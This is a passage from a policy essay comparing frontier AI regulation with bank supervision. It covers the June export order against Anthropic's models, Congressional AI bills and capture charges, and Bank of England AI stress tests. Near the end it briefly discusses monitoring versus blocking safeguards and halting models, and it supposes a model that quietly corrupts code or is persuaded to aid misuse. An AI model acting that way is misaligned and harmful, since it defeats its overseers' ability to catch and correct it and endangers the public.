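Congress gave the government export controls to keep sensitive technology from foreigners. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the June measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, so it nominally fitted the law's purpose. The models may also have posed a real danger, since they were good at finding ways to attack computers. But the digital-rights group EFF objects that other models with similar abilities faced only the voluntary framework, not export controls.

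Anthropic was also fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court at the time. Writing in Lawfare, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the government's order a "standardless export letter" based on disputed technical facts and personality conflicts. Cochrane had warned that a president could turn financial rules against anyone he chose, and critics suspected something similar here. The suspicion is hard to prove or disprove because the department had no published standard for judging its decision.

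OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models later that month, after pressure from the administration. OpenAI said it didn't want this kind of government access to become the long-term default, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but didn't publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*), so a developer that wants to comply can't read the rules.

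These decisions changed two companies' releases within weeks, so they were not a ritual. They also show that an official with an old power and no published standard can act quickly for good or bad reasons. The American withdrawal from climate supervision showed how easily a later board can reverse an implied mandate. With AI, the more immediate problem was that officials could apply an implied mandate to a single company.

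### Bills, and the charge of capture

Three proposals in Congress would give the government an explicit mandate, though none was law in early December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the newsletter Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

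The proposals differ in how much they leave to the regulator. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to begin, which is a long time given that METR's review was out of date after three months.

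All three would remove the complaint that Commerce lacks authority, but they wouldn't by themselves prevent favouritism. A law that lets officials block "dangerous" models without saying how they must decide could allow a repeat of what happened in June, this time lawfully. Rozenshtein notes that when Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a model, he also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

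In November Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and control over the pace of development. One limit would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

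Capture is a different objection from mandate, because a legislature can have the authority to pass a law that mainly helps the market leader. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises the capture objection from the other political side. He wants regulation and agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but he doubts that Anthropic should write the rules, noting that it is winning the race and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

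The charge has some substance, because fixed compliance costs would burden small developers most, as they do small insurers. Lawmakers can address this with exemptions, as California does for some duties. A waiting period less obviously favors the leading developer, because it applies first to whoever has the strongest model.

The best evidence for Sacks's view is probably a bill that Anthropic drafted earlier in the autumn. It leaked, and Mowshowitz, who generally favours stricter rules, judged that it would have overridden so much state law that it wasn't clearly better than no bill. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled it better. Congress can reduce the danger by taking the company's technical advice but deciding for itself how much state law to override.

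### When bank supervisors test for AI

Financial supervisors deal with both climate and AI. In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called for the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat customers, to run AI-specific stress tests. The aim was to prepare firms for market shocks caused by automated systems. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reports that the committee also accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach.

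The Bank answered on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor, rejected the accusation but agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis are valuable for AI, particularly because its future is so uncertain. The Bank is working out a range of plausible economic outcomes from AI and will make sure that its general stress tests cover them, but Breeden didn't commit it to a separate AI stress test. It is also adding AI to its tests of cyber security and operations, and studying whether AI trading agents might all buy or sell at once.

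All of this falls within the Bank's mandate. Breeden refers repeatedly to its statutory objectives, and every scenario in the letter concerns harm to banks, insurers or markets. The Bank would consider how an engineered virus affected loans and insurance claims, and leave prevention to others. The PRA made the same distinction when it declined to ask insurers about their own effect on the climate.

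Cochrane's five-year limit doesn't exclude AI either. Breeden mentions that worries about AI disruption had already contributed to a fall in software companies' shares early in 2026, and that private lenders had growing exposure to those companies. Such losses could reach a bank well before a loan made today falls due.

The Bank's approach treats AI as one more source of shocks, which is close to what Waller wanted for climate. Like Waller's, it could miss a particular exposure, here the banks' reliance on a shared supplier. Suppose ten banks each have a 2% chance of a serious AI failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that five or more banks have one in the same year is less than one in a million. If all ten rely on the same provider and its failure disables them all, the chance is 2%. An ordinary capital test wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

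To address this, the Treasury Committee also wanted the government to designate the main AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026, which would bring the services they sell to financial firms under direct oversight. Breeden replied that the Treasury was still gathering evidence and had not yet designated any. The powers to do so had existed for more than a year, so the committee's "wait and see" criticism seems fair on this point.

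### What could do the work of capital

Cochrane's alternative to climate scenarios was more bank capital, which absorbs a loss whatever caused it. This works because a bank's failure is mainly a financial loss, which money can cover. An AI developer could also hold more capital to pay for some of the damage after a cyberattack, but that capital wouldn't stop an epidemic or bring back the people it killed.

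Capital also gives shareholders something to lose, and liability can do the same for a developer. A court can measure the harm afterwards, so no official has to estimate it in advance, which avoids much of the false precision. But the hypothetical developer worth $100 billion would still release its model early, because it couldn't pay for a $500 billion catastrophe. The threat of losing everything would outweigh the $2 billion gain only if the developer were worth more than $200 billion. Liability therefore works better for a $1 billion attack than for the disasters that worry people most.

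Compulsory insurance would make more money available and give an insurer a reason to inspect the developer's safeguards. But no underwriter could set a sensible premium from a range as wide as the one in the power-grid example. Lawmakers could fix the amount of cover at a round number, as a supervisor might with a climate buffer, but the public would again bear any losses above that amount.

Security comes closer to Cochrane's idea, because it doesn't require anyone to guess the attacker's plan. A developer that keeps its model from being stolen protects it from terrorists, criminals and foreign spies. Strict limits on what a model can do inside the company's own systems would also help against several kinds of misalignment. Neither measure does much to stop a customer from persuading the model to help with something terrible, so the developer still has to foresee some misuse.

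For now, the models' own limitations may be the nearest equivalent to a capital buffer. Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was low mainly because of these limitations, a reason that would hold even if Anthropic had overlooked a particular danger. But while a bank can replace lost capital by retaining profits, a developer's buffer shrinks as it succeeds in making its models more capable.

The ability to halt a model is the other serious candidate. It works even against unforeseen causes, as long as somebody notices in time and the harm is reversible. Anthropic separates monitoring that reviews a model's activity afterwards from safeguards that block an action before it happens. Reviewing afterwards may be enough if a model has quietly corrupted some code, but it is useless once somebody has released a virus. A developer also can't recall a model that thieves have copied or that it has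 released for public download.

The June episode at least showed that a developer can take its most advanced models out of service at short notice. But a halt would be a shock to customers, and a bigger one as banks and insurers build the models into their daily work. A developer or a government might hesitate to order a halt for that reason. Financial supervisors could make the decision easier by asking firms how they would manage without their main AI provider for 19 days, the time between the June order and the models' return.
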